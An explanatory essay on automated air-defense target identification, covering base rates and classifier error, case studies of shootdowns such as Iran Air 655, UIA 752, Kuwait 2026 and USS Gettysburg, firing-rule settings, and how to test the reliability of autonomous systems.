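Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a region with 10 hostile tracks and 990 harmless ones, it flags an average of 9.9 of each, so a track labelled hostile is as likely to be harmless as hostile.

In general, if p is the share of tracks that are hostile, s the share of hostiles the classifier catches and f the share of harmless tracks it wrongly flags, then

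chance that a flagged track is hostile = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

The classifier is the same in every row of this table. Only the traffic changes.

| Traffic among 1,000 tracks | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hostile, 999 harmless | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |
| 10 hostile, 990 harmless | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 hostile, 900 harmless | 99 | 9 | 92% |
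| 900 hostile, 100 harmless | 891 | 1 | 99.9% |

The last row resembles a closed combat zone, where airliners have left and most of what approaches is attacking, so an officer has good reason to trust the label. But a harmless aircraft that strays into the zone is no safer, because the classifier still has a 1% chance of flagging it. If the commander also loosens the criteria because "everything out there is hostile", that aircraft is in more danger than before.

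Real war zones also contain many friendly aircraft. According to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026), US forces flew nearly 36,000 combat sorties in the main phase of the 2026 war against Iran. It also reports that US and allied defenses intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles during the conflict. These counts may not cover the same dates, and they leave out airliners and the weapons that got through, but they suggest almost five friendly flights for every object intercepted. With that mix, the classifier's "hostile" label would be right about 95% of the time, but if it classified each sortie once, it would wrongly label about 360 friendly flights as hostile.

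An independent second check greatly reduces false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and the crew fires only when both agree, the 990 harmless tracks produce 0.1 false alarms instead of 9.9, while the chance of missing a given hostile rises from 1% to 2%. These figures hold only if the two checks' errors are independent. Two programs that read the same faulty radar will tend to make the same mistakes. In a region full of airliners, a missing IFF reply adds almost no information, because none of the airliners would reply either.

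Base rates also change what a confidence score means. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples. If its scores are accurate for that mix, a score of 0.93 means the evidence favors "hostile" by about 13 to 1. Where only one track in a hundred is hostile, a track with that score has about a 12% chance of being hostile, so an officer who reads 0.93 as a 93% chance would badly overestimate the danger.

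### What machine learning adds, and how it fails

A trained network can combine many weak clues that are hard to write as rules, such as small changes in the flicker of a radar echo or the way a drone holds its height in wind. It also processes the thousandth track the same way as the first. For small drones, which carry no military transponder and can look like birds on radar, a trained network may be the only practical way to sort the tracks quickly enough.

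A classifier's most awkward weakness is in handling objects unlike any in its training data. A typical classifier turns its raw values for each known class into shares that add up to one. Suppose an unfamiliar glider gets raw values of 5 for "drone", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "light aircraft". The usual formula raises e, about 2.718, to each value and divides by the total, which gives "drone" a score of 0.98. That score means only that "drone" fits much better than the other two labels, and none of the three may fit at all. In a 2015 experiment on ordinary image classifiers, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that look like static to people but that the classifiers labeled as familiar objects with confidence scores above 99%.

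Engineers can have the system label a track "unknown" and withhold a decision when the input differs too much from the training data. They have to set the threshold for this, and a strict one sends more tracks back to a human operator who doesn't have time to assess them.

Enemies also try to cause mistakes. A cheap drone with a radar reflector can return the echo of a much larger aircraft, and Russia sends simple Gerbera decoys among its attack drones against Ukraine. The classifier may in one sense be right to label a decoy hostile, since the enemy sent it, but the defender still wastes an interceptor. An attacker can also make a weapon resemble something harmless. A classifier's past error rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against objects designed to defeat it.

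A classifier can fail just as badly without any enemy effort when conditions differ from those it was trained on. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognizing missiles on the ground. It did well with the sensor angle it had trained on, but with a different sensor and angle it was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%. The program worked on images of ground targets, and newer networks are better, but a radar classifier faces the same problem when it moves from a desert range to a coast with sea clutter and flocks of birds.

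Test results can overstate how well a classifier will recognize drones in flights and places it has not seen. If engineers film one drone flight and divide the frames at random between training and testing, the test contains near copies of the training pictures. Testing on whole flights, sites and drone types kept out of training gives a lower but more realistic score.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Both airliners and military aircraft used the airport, and the Americans expected Iranian F-14 fighters there. Flight 655, an Airbus, left late and climbed along a civilian airway that led toward the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

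The ship's sensors had mostly been right. Recordings from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, show an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian transponder code. But people in the control room reported an F-14 descending and gaining speed as it approached.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed part of this to how the ship read transponder replies. An operator chose the area from which the ship accepted replies. He had probably left that area set over the airport after the airliner moved on, and so mistook a military code from another aircraft on the runway for the airliner's. A sailor who checked the airline timetable also failed to find the flight.

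The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty pointed to stress and to men who unconsciously misread the data to fit the attack they expected. Later analysts have suggested that a change of track number also contributed. The system gave the airliner a new number, and someone who called up the old one may have seen a different aircraft that really was descending. The ship also sent radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

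Software that used the recorded altitude and the civilian transponder code would probably have done better than the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, who believed the climbing aircraft was descending. But much depends on the rule for firing. A rule to fire at any aircraft that flies straight at the ship, ignores warnings and sends no friendly military reply would also have destroyed Flight 655. Automation can also misidentify aircraft, as it did when US Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. A more modest use of automation in 1988 would have been a large display showing the crew that the aircraft was climbing.

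### Ukraine International Airlines 752

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its air defenses were on alert for an American counterattack. Iran did not close its airspace, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, left Tehran for Kyiv about an hour late, with permission from air traffic control and a working transponder. Within minutes, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards unit launched two short-range missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard.

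Iran first denied a shootdown, then admitted it three days later. According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the missile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching the capital from the southwest. The operator took it for a threat, tried to report it, got no answer and fired without the permission he needed. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

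Canada's forensic team, which had no direct access to the Iranian evidence, found no sign of a planned attack on the airliner but thought Iran's explanation left out too much, including how such a large alignment error arose and went unnoticed. The evidence for the sensor fault therefore comes largely from Iran, the state responsible. Even if that account is correct, the radar data included other clues, since cruise missiles normally fly low and this target was climbing through thousands of feet.

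An autonomous launcher with the same misaligned radar and no outside data would have put the airliner in the same wrong place, and a check against the air corridors would have made the plane look more suspicious. The launcher might still have held fire if its criteria for a cruise missile included height. A networked system could have done much better, because it would have received the 737's broadcast position, found no radar track there, and found a track with the same speed and height somewhere else. If other airliners that morning showed the same angular error, software could have traced the fault to the radar within minutes. An autonomous system would be useful here if it compared sources and held fire when they disagreed, which requires a data link the launcher crew apparently did not have.

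### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Outsiders may learn little about a false engagement, as happened in Kuwait. At about 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over the country. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (CENTCOM, 2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Fifteen months earlier, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* had shot down a US Navy fighter. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes a pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before that incident.

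"Air defenses" can mean a missile battery or a fighter on patrol, and early accounts disagreed about which had shot down three US F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot battery, and presented the case as a warning about AI. The Wall Street Journal's sources instead said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Yim (2026) noted in *A Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter jet caused the accidental downing* that Reuters could not immediately verify this account.

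Later evidence suggests that the fighter was responsible. People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. An unconfirmed video, which TWZ considered probably genuine, appears to show a short-range, heat-seeking missile and an F/A-18 close to an F-15E. A missile of that type would also fit the crews' survival, because it has a small warhead and homes in on the engines at the back of the aircraft. It is less certain that one Kuwaiti aircraft fired all three shots.

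It is still unknown why the pilot fired. No public account establishes whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, what the Kuwaiti radar operators saw, or what they told the pilot. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a controller on the ground might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing what he expected, but he found even that hard to believe. TWZ thought it highly improbable that anyone would make the same mistake three times at close range, but a single mistake could explain all the shots if the pilot wrongly believed the whole formation was Iranian.

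Three unnamed Iranian pilots gave another explanation in a June interview on state television, reported by Binnie (2026) in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. They said they had flown two F-5 jets below 50 feet to bomb a US camp in Kuwait, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15s. The claim serves Iranian propaganda, and the dates fit badly. The pilots said their raid took place on March 1, the second day of the war, but the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of March 2, Kuwait time. It was still March 1 in Washington, which may account for the mismatch, but it is unclear why Iranian pilots would use the US date.

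As of October 5, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, without identifying who fired or why. The incident is therefore weak evidence for or against autonomous weapons. If the account that a fighter shot them down is right, a person in the cockpit fired, and people who first cited the incident in arguments about AI were wrong about which weapon was involved.

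A machine might still have prevented it. An image classifier trained on F-15Es from many angles could have warned the pilot before he fired, and a shared track of the American flight could have warned his controller. Either would have had to work despite any wrong label from the ground. An automatic system that trusted such a label without checking it could have fired at all three aircraft faster than the pilot did.

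The day before, the opposite error had occurred in Kuwait when an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, killing six soldiers about 20 minutes after an "all clear". An Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found that radar had never detected the drone. A better classifier would not have saved the soldiers, because it would have had no track to label. The F-15Es went down about 21 hours later, and Ukrainska Pravda relays an account that Kuwaiti officials were on edge when aircraft appeared on their radar. A commander who has just lost people to an attack that got through has an obvious reason to loosen the criteria for firing, though there is no public evidence that the Kuwaitis did so.

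## Command rules that limit what the system may shoot

A commander loosens an automatic battery's firing criteria by changing its settings, so someone has to translate the commander's intent into numerical limits before the attack.

### From an order to settings

Suppose the commander of a battery at an airfield wants the battery to stop cruise missiles tonight without endangering flights. His staff might enter the settings below, which use illustrative values.

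| Setting | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Cruise missiles only | A jet with the wrong label counts as a missile |
| Speed | 200 to 350 m/s | Many jets fly at these speeds too |
| Altitude | Below 300 m | A missile that arrives higher gets through |
| Approach direction | Course passes within 3 km of the runway | A missile can turn late |
| Defended area | Within 15 km of the runway | A town 20 km away has no protection |
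| No-fire corridor | 4 km wide, along the landing route | An attacker can fly down it |
| Time limit | 22:00 to 02:00 | The raid starts at 02:10 |
| Interceptors | Two per target, eight in all | The fifth missile meets no automatic fire |
| Return to manual control | A flight is overdue or the IFF fails a test | The crew takes over in mid-attack |

A track must meet every condition before the battery fires, so each added condition makes a false engagement less likely but also makes it more likely that a real threat gets through.

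Some settings also depend on a prediction. To apply the approach limit, the computer extends the object's course in a straight line and works out how close it will pass:

closest distance = present distance × sin(angle between the object's course and the direct line to the runway).

An aircraft 30 km away whose course points 10 degrees off the runway will pass 5.2 km from it, outside the 3 km limit. If the radar has the course wrong by 5 degrees, the calculated distance can fall to 2.6 km, and the same aircraft qualifies as a target. The staff can narrow the limit or make the software wait for a steadier track, but waiting uses up time.

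Settings can also conflict. A cruise missile may fly down the no-fire corridor, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether the system may fire at it there. Forbidding this gives an attacker who discovers the corridor a safe route to the runway, but allowing it means the corridor no longer protects an airliner that the software has labelled a missile.

The Department of Defense directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that the commander must choose. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or request the operator's input. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

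### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis, the combat system the *Vincennes* carried in 1988, now runs on nearly all of the US Navy's large surface warships. Crews configure it with if-then rules called doctrine statements. For example, if a track comes from a certain sector, flies fast and low, and gives no friendly reply, a statement might have Aegis treat it as an anti-ship missile and respond in a given mode. Several statements can be active at once, so a ship may respond automatically to sea-skimming missiles while its crew makes every decision about aircraft.

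Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, describes four modes in his book *Army of None* (2018):

- In Manual, people carry out the engagement themselves.
- In Semi-Auto, the software does part of the work of preparing a shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- In Auto SM, the software does more of that work, but a person must still approve the shot, despite the name.
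- In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets the statement unless someone stops it.

Only Auto-Special delegates the decision to fire. The captain is responsible for which doctrine statements are active and in which mode, though he can let the tactical action officer, who directs combat from the ship's control room, act for him. Scharre also describes a physical switch that blocks every launch, whatever the statements permit, so a crew that distrusts the software can stop it from firing without first finding the faulty rule.

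Rich Calabrese, Lockheed Martin's director for these systems, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis* that Aegis has always been able, in theory, to operate fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. He also said there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", a contractor's generalization that holds only for the fastest attacks.

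Calabrese expects crews to rely on "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts without asking and the superior steps in only to forbid something. The Australian Army Research Centre calls the same practice among naval officers "command by veto" and defines it as authority delegated within set limits and used in the presence of the officer who delegated it. The officer's presence matters because he can see what his subordinate sees. A subordinate may also hesitate or ask a question when something looks odd, while Aegis in Auto-Special pauses only where a rule requires it.

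Crews can test a new doctrine statement before they need it. They can replay a week of recorded air traffic and count how many airliners the system would have engaged under the new statement. The replay won't include an attack, but it can expose a limit that is far too loose.

### Iron Dome asks where the rocket will land

Israel's Iron Dome, developed by the arms company Rafael, applies a narrower test. Its radar tracks a rocket, and its software predicts where the rocket will fall. If that point is in open country, the battery does not fire, which saves an interceptor.

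This works because an unguided rocket can't steer once its motor has burned out. Without air resistance, its range is

range = speed² × sin(2 × launch angle) ÷ gravity.

A rocket's range depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% error in measuring the speed becomes an error of about 2% in the range. For a rocket that flies 10 km, the predicted impact point is typically off by 200 m. If the prediction puts the impact 400 m short of a town and the errors follow a bell curve, the rocket has about a 2% chance of reaching the town. At 200 m short, the chance is 16%. If the commander has told the battery to fire whenever the chance exceeds 5%, it would ignore the first rocket and engage the second. Tracking a rocket for longer improves the prediction but leaves less time to intercept it.

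The rule still depends on its settings. In March 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired a volley of interceptors at machine-gun bullets from Gaza, and the Israeli military blamed settings that were too sensitive. The predicted impact point is much less useful against drones because they can turn. During the fighting in May 2021, Iron Dome shot down one of Israel's own Skylark drones.

Public accounts differ on the human role in firing. In some, soldiers approve each launch that the software recommends. In others, the system fires automatically and the crew can stop it. Both could be true at different times if crews change modes, as they do on Aegis ships. Either way, people exercise much of their judgment when they draw the protected areas, because the system will not launch an interceptor to defend a village left off the map.

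### Many radars and many launchers

A traditional Patriot battery fires using data from its own radar. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, built by Northrop Grumman, connects radars and launchers in one network, so a launcher can fire at a target that only another unit's radar detects. In an Army test in New Mexico in July 2021, one target drone jammed the defenders' radars while another flew like a cruise missile, and the network still provided good enough data for a Patriot interceptor to hit the second drone. The Army is also providing the system for the defense of Guam, according to GovCon Wire's *Could AI Boost Golden Dome's Autonomy?* (2025).

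A network also stops units from wasting shots on the same target. If three launchers that can't communicate each pick one of three drones at random, they have a 6 in 27 chance (22%) of picking three different ones. On average, nearly one drone gets through without anyone firing at it. A shared computer can assign one drone to each launcher.

The units must first agree on what is in the sky. If the north alignments of two radars differ by half a degree, the radars will place the same aircraft, 100 km away, at points about 870 m apart. A four-second delay in passing on the data adds another kilometer for a jet flying at 250 m/s. The software may then show two tracks for one aircraft, and the friendly label may be attached to only one of them. In automatic mode, the battery could fire at the unlabeled track. If engineers let the software merge tracks that are farther apart, it will instead merge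 a friendly jet and a nearby missile into one track.

Two units may also agree on a track's position but disagree on its identity because an update reached only one of them. A network can make such errors worse, because a wrong label that spreads can put an aircraft at risk from every launcher on its route, rather than only while it is within range of one battery.

Allies may not be on the network. They can exchange tracks over Link 16, the radio data link that many Western forces use, but those tracks are often too coarse to guide a missile, and governments may withhold some data from each other. Forces outside the network rely on agreed corridors, liaison officers and voice radio, which are slow when plans change during an attack. Before switching on automatic fire, a commander should know which friendly aircraft can't be labeled as friendly on his screen.

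### When communication fails

The right response to a broken link depends on which link has failed. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start choosing its own targets if it loses contact. That rule doesn't settle what a crewed or autonomous battery should do. The fallbacks below would suit many air defense units.

| What fails | Sensible fallback |
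|---|---|
| Link to headquarters | The local commander decides under weapons tight; automatic fire continues only against missiles heading for the unit |
| Data from other radars | The battery drops tracks that its own radar can't confirm within seconds |
| IFF or air traffic data | Automatic fire stops for every target class that an aircraft could be mistaken for |
| Link between crew and launcher | The launcher starts no new engagements |
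| Link to a missile in flight | The missile destroys itself unless its seeker has already found the assigned target |

Burak Oktenli, who writes about controls on autonomous systems for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says a system should abort a high-stakes action when authorization fails to arrive, instead of going ahead because nobody objected. This rule suits an attack drone, because a missed strike can usually wait. In air defense, holding fire can let a missile hit the ship. An enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the link and attacking a battery that will not fire without authorization.

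Giving the battery more freedom to fire when it loses contact would be worse, because an enemy could then cause a shootdown of friendly aircraft just by jamming. A reasonable compromise is that a lost link never widens the machine's authority, but the battery may still take a small class of self-defense shots that the commander approved in advance. The commander also needs to limit how old the data used for firing can be. An airliner flying at 250 m/s is 7.5 km away from where a 30-second-old picture shows it.

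The fallback for a failed link matters more if launchers have no crew. GovCon Wire reports that Francisco Lozano, the general in charge of the Army's missile programs, wants to replace the usual two or three people at a launcher with missiles in containers that need a check only every couple of weeks. If the link to a container fails, nobody will be there to look at the sky or unplug the launcher.

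### The *Gettysburg* shoots down a US fighter

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. A year later the Navy published a redacted investigation. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training and a lack of both cohesion in the strike group and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

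The *Gettysburg* ran air defense for the group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its crew did not help plan that day's air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Seck adds that the air defense plan for the night had not been fully approved and did not reach every unit.

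The strike aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. GMT. Link 16 was down from about 6 until just after 9. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who called his superiors to object.

Later, as the jets came back to land, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people aboard the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The cruiser had reduced the coverage of its main radar so that its own helicopter could land, and the group's radar plane was having radar trouble. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty that night. The crew labelled two returning jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

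At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the cruiser fired at the first jet, which was on its way to land. The jet's two crew members thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Within about a minute, the ship fired at a second jet, whose crew switched on the afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

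Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." On the carrier, the group's military lawyer had noticed that the supposed missile was showing as friendly. Seck reports that the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's commander, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the group's admiral should have stepped in to prevent the second shot.

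The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This matters for the argument from speed, because the crew expected fast missiles but had time to find out that these were jets. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

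Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account of that technology in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy published its report and relied on unnamed sources. In his version, one operator did receive a valid IFF reply from the jet, but the ship lost sight of the aircraft when it reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the jet reappeared, someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. The published findings confirm the faults in the IFF and the data link, but many of the details appear only in Eyer's account.

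The IFF software fault also affected other ships. A Navy official told The War Zone that since the incident, the service had spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

Tighter settings could have helped. A no-fire corridor along the carrier's landing route might have protected both jets, although a real missile could have used the same route to reach the carrier. Requiring the captain to check with the carrier after one engagement before firing again might have prevented the shot at the second jet, which narrowly escaped. Under either rule, the IFF would still have been broken and the cruiser's crew would still not have known that jets were in the air.

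### Limits fixed in advance and limits enforced while the system runs

Several proposals would set the limits more formally. One of them, Brennan Deveraux's US Army monograph (Deveraux, 2026), finds a gap in Pentagon policy on how to employ lethal autonomous weapons. He would fill it by treating certification, authority, restrictions and accountability as decisions that people make when they shape a mission. Someone would then be responsible for each setting, so if an automatic battery shot down an airliner, investigators could ask who had approved its altitude limit and on what evidence.

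In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients decide about their medical treatment before they lose the capacity to choose. A commander would authorize a system's future actions after studying it in training, trials and simulations, with engagements slowed down so that she could follow each of its choices. Devitt compares this to informed consent. The commander's signature would not make her morally responsible if the staff or the manufacturer had kept relevant facts from her, such as a serious IFF fault.

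Devitt also reports the best evidence against her idea, which is that advance directives in medicine often fail to improve the outcomes that matter because illness rarely follows the course people planned for. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to functions that people have planned for and can't change their minds about the agreement. Her reply is more convincing for a gun that protects one ship from sea-skimming missiles than for a network that covers a busy region.

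In other proposals, the computer enforces the limits during the engagement. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Rules of engagement policies automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, would have software do all the checking and enforcement of the rules of engagement, with people intervening only to override it. Oktenli wants the check to be separate from the AI, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI does not control, so that an enemy who deceives the AI can't also make it exceed its limits. For a learned classifier, this could be a small separate program that blocks any shot outside the approved altitudes, sectors and hours, regardless of the classifier's confidence. He would also vary the machine's authority with the stakes and make it pause before serious actions. A battery has time for such a pause against a slow drone but not against a fast missile.

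Aegis already has a limit of this kind. According to Eyer, the ship automatically queries the target before every launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. The *Gettysburg* fired anyway, probably, he thinks, because IFF messages were getting stuck in the computer. Because faulty data can defeat even a check outside the AI, the check should also test whether the equipment is working, for example by querying a friendly aircraft whose position is known, and block automatic fire if the expected reply doesn't come.

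Critics of all these schemes object that no one can foresee every case. Even ten doctrine statements that a crew can switch on or off separately give 1,024 combinations, without counting differences in traffic or weather, or a broken radio. Most of the failures on the *Gettysburg* were ordinary, but it would have been hard to write a rule for that particular combination of them.

The rules don't have to cover every case, however, if they list what the system may shoot and forbid everything else. The system then holds fire on an object nobody anticipated, unless the object happens to fit the list. An unforeseen weapon gets through for the same reason, which a commander may accept over a city full of air traffic but not on a ship under attack. The list also doesn't protect a friendly jet mislabeled as a missile, because the jet then fits the list. The remaining protection is a quick way to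 withdraw permission to fire. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, people on the carrier and in the targeted jets knew about the mistake before the people who could stop it acted. A network could let any friendly unit send a coded signal that suspends automatic fire at one track, though an enemy who captured the code could use it to protect his missiles.

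## How reliable the system must be and how that can be shown

Even a battery with tight limits and a quick way to stop it will sometimes let an attacker through (a leaker) or shoot at something harmless (a false engagement). The commander who switches on automatic fire needs to know how often it makes these mistakes.

### Trading leakers for false engagements

Suppose the software gives every track a threat score and fires when the score passes a threshold. Harmless tracks score 0 on average and hostile ones 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the two curves overlap.

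| Firing threshold | False engagements per 10,000 harmless tracks | Hostile tracks ignored per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 228 | 2 |
| 3 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 50 |

To get below one false engagement in 10,000, the commander has to raise the threshold to about 3.7, and the battery then fails to engage 39 of every 100 attackers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure only by increasing the other, but better information can reduce both. If a second sensor raised the average hostile score from 4 to 6, the battery would fail to engage only about one attacker in 100 at the same threshold.

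Crews make a similar trade-off when they choose a mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi warplane hit the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship normally kept its Phalanx gun in manual mode, and the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said he used manual mode so that the gun would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships. An industry source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* questioned that reason, saying that a crew can program Phalanx to search only for objects as fast as a rocket. If the source was right, a narrower setting would have protected friendly aircraft without switching off automatic fire. The next year, also in the Gulf, the crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down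 an airliner.

### Why a single reliability figure means little

A claim that a system is "99% reliable" could refer to the share of hours its radar works, of interceptors that hit, or of tracks it labels correctly. Even a clearly defined figure holds only for the settings and threats tested. A battery that stops 95% of cruise missiles may do much worse against drones, and loosening its altitude limit changes both how often it misses threats and how often it mistakes other aircraft for them.

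It was difficult to establish how often Patriot missiles intercepted Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to University of Notre Dame course notes, the US Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 80% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, then lowered this to 70%. A witness later told Congress that the rate could be below 10%, "perhaps even zero". Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as an interception. Samuel Cox, a naval intelligence officer in that war and later the Navy's history director, recalls in *Operation Desert Storm, Part 7 (February-March 1991)* that the Iraqi missiles were breaking up because they were badly designed. An observer who saw a Patriot explode near a disintegrating Scud could easily have counted it as a success.

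The number of tracks matters just as much. If p is the chance of firing at any one harmless track and n is the number of harmless tracks, then

chance of at least one false engagement = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the system fires on one in 10,000 harmless tracks, a battery that sees 200 of them in a night has a 2% chance of a false engagement. Fifty such batteries would see 300,000 harmless tracks in a month and fire on about 30. A government that would accept at most a 1% chance of any false engagement in that month would need an error rate of about one in 30 million.

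Commanders can avoid most of that burden by restricting automatic fire. A setting that covers only ballistic missiles excludes nearly every aircraft for physical reasons, which are better evidence than any test a military could afford. Limiting automatic fire to four hours also reduces the number of harmless tracks the system can fire at.

### Thirty thousand tracks without an error

Suppose a system has handled n harmless tracks in testing without a single false engagement. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a system with a small error rate can get through a short test by luck. The chance that it does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this chance at 5% gives np = 3.0, so

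with 95% confidence, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

Showing that a system makes fewer than one false engagement in 10,000 tracks takes about 30,000 test tracks without a false engagement. A system that averaged one in 10,000 would pass that test only one time in 20. If the system makes one false engagement during the test, the test needs about 47,000 tracks, and with two it needs about 63,000.

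A test range that flies 20 aircraft a day would need more than four years to reach 30,000 flights. Testing the software on recorded air traffic costs much less. Engineers can also connect the software to a working radar, disconnect the launchers, and log every track it would have fired at. In a busy region, they might collect 30,000 harmless tracks within weeks.

The rule holds only if the test tracks resemble the ones the system will meet and each adds new information. Flying the same jet past the same radar 30,000 times proves little about other aircraft. Ordinary traffic also rarely includes the combinations of problems that cause trouble in war, such as the returning jets, failed data link and faulty identification equipment on the night the *Gettysburg* fired at two US fighters. A system could pass a test on a month of airliner traffic while its error rate in such conditions remained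 unknown.

Hostile targets are even scarcer, so it is harder to prove how often they would get through. If a system hits its target in all 20 live shots, we can be 95% confident only that it misses less than about 14% of the time.

### What simulation can add

A simulation can run a million engagements overnight, including some that nobody could stage, such as an airliner with a failed transponder flying through a missile attack. Engineers can also repeat a run and change one detail at a time until the system makes a mistake.

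Simulation results are only as good as the simulation's model of the enemy. Suppose 1% of real attacks use a tactic the programmers never imagined, and the system fails against half of those. It will let through at least 0.5% of all real attacks, even if it stopped every attack in a million simulated runs. More runs won't reveal the problem, because they all use the same model. An enemy also has a reason to look for tactics the model leaves out.

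Engineers can check a simulation by using it to predict the result of a live test before they run the test. If the predictions are accurate across several different tests, the engineers have some reason to trust the simulation for similar cases. For other cases, simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain, and the faults it finds can help testers choose which expensive live trials to run.

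### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the federal auditor GAO, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile should appear next and examined only that part of the sky, known as the range gate. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. The calculated time was therefore too small by about one part in a million, so the error in seconds grew the longer the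 battery ran.

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

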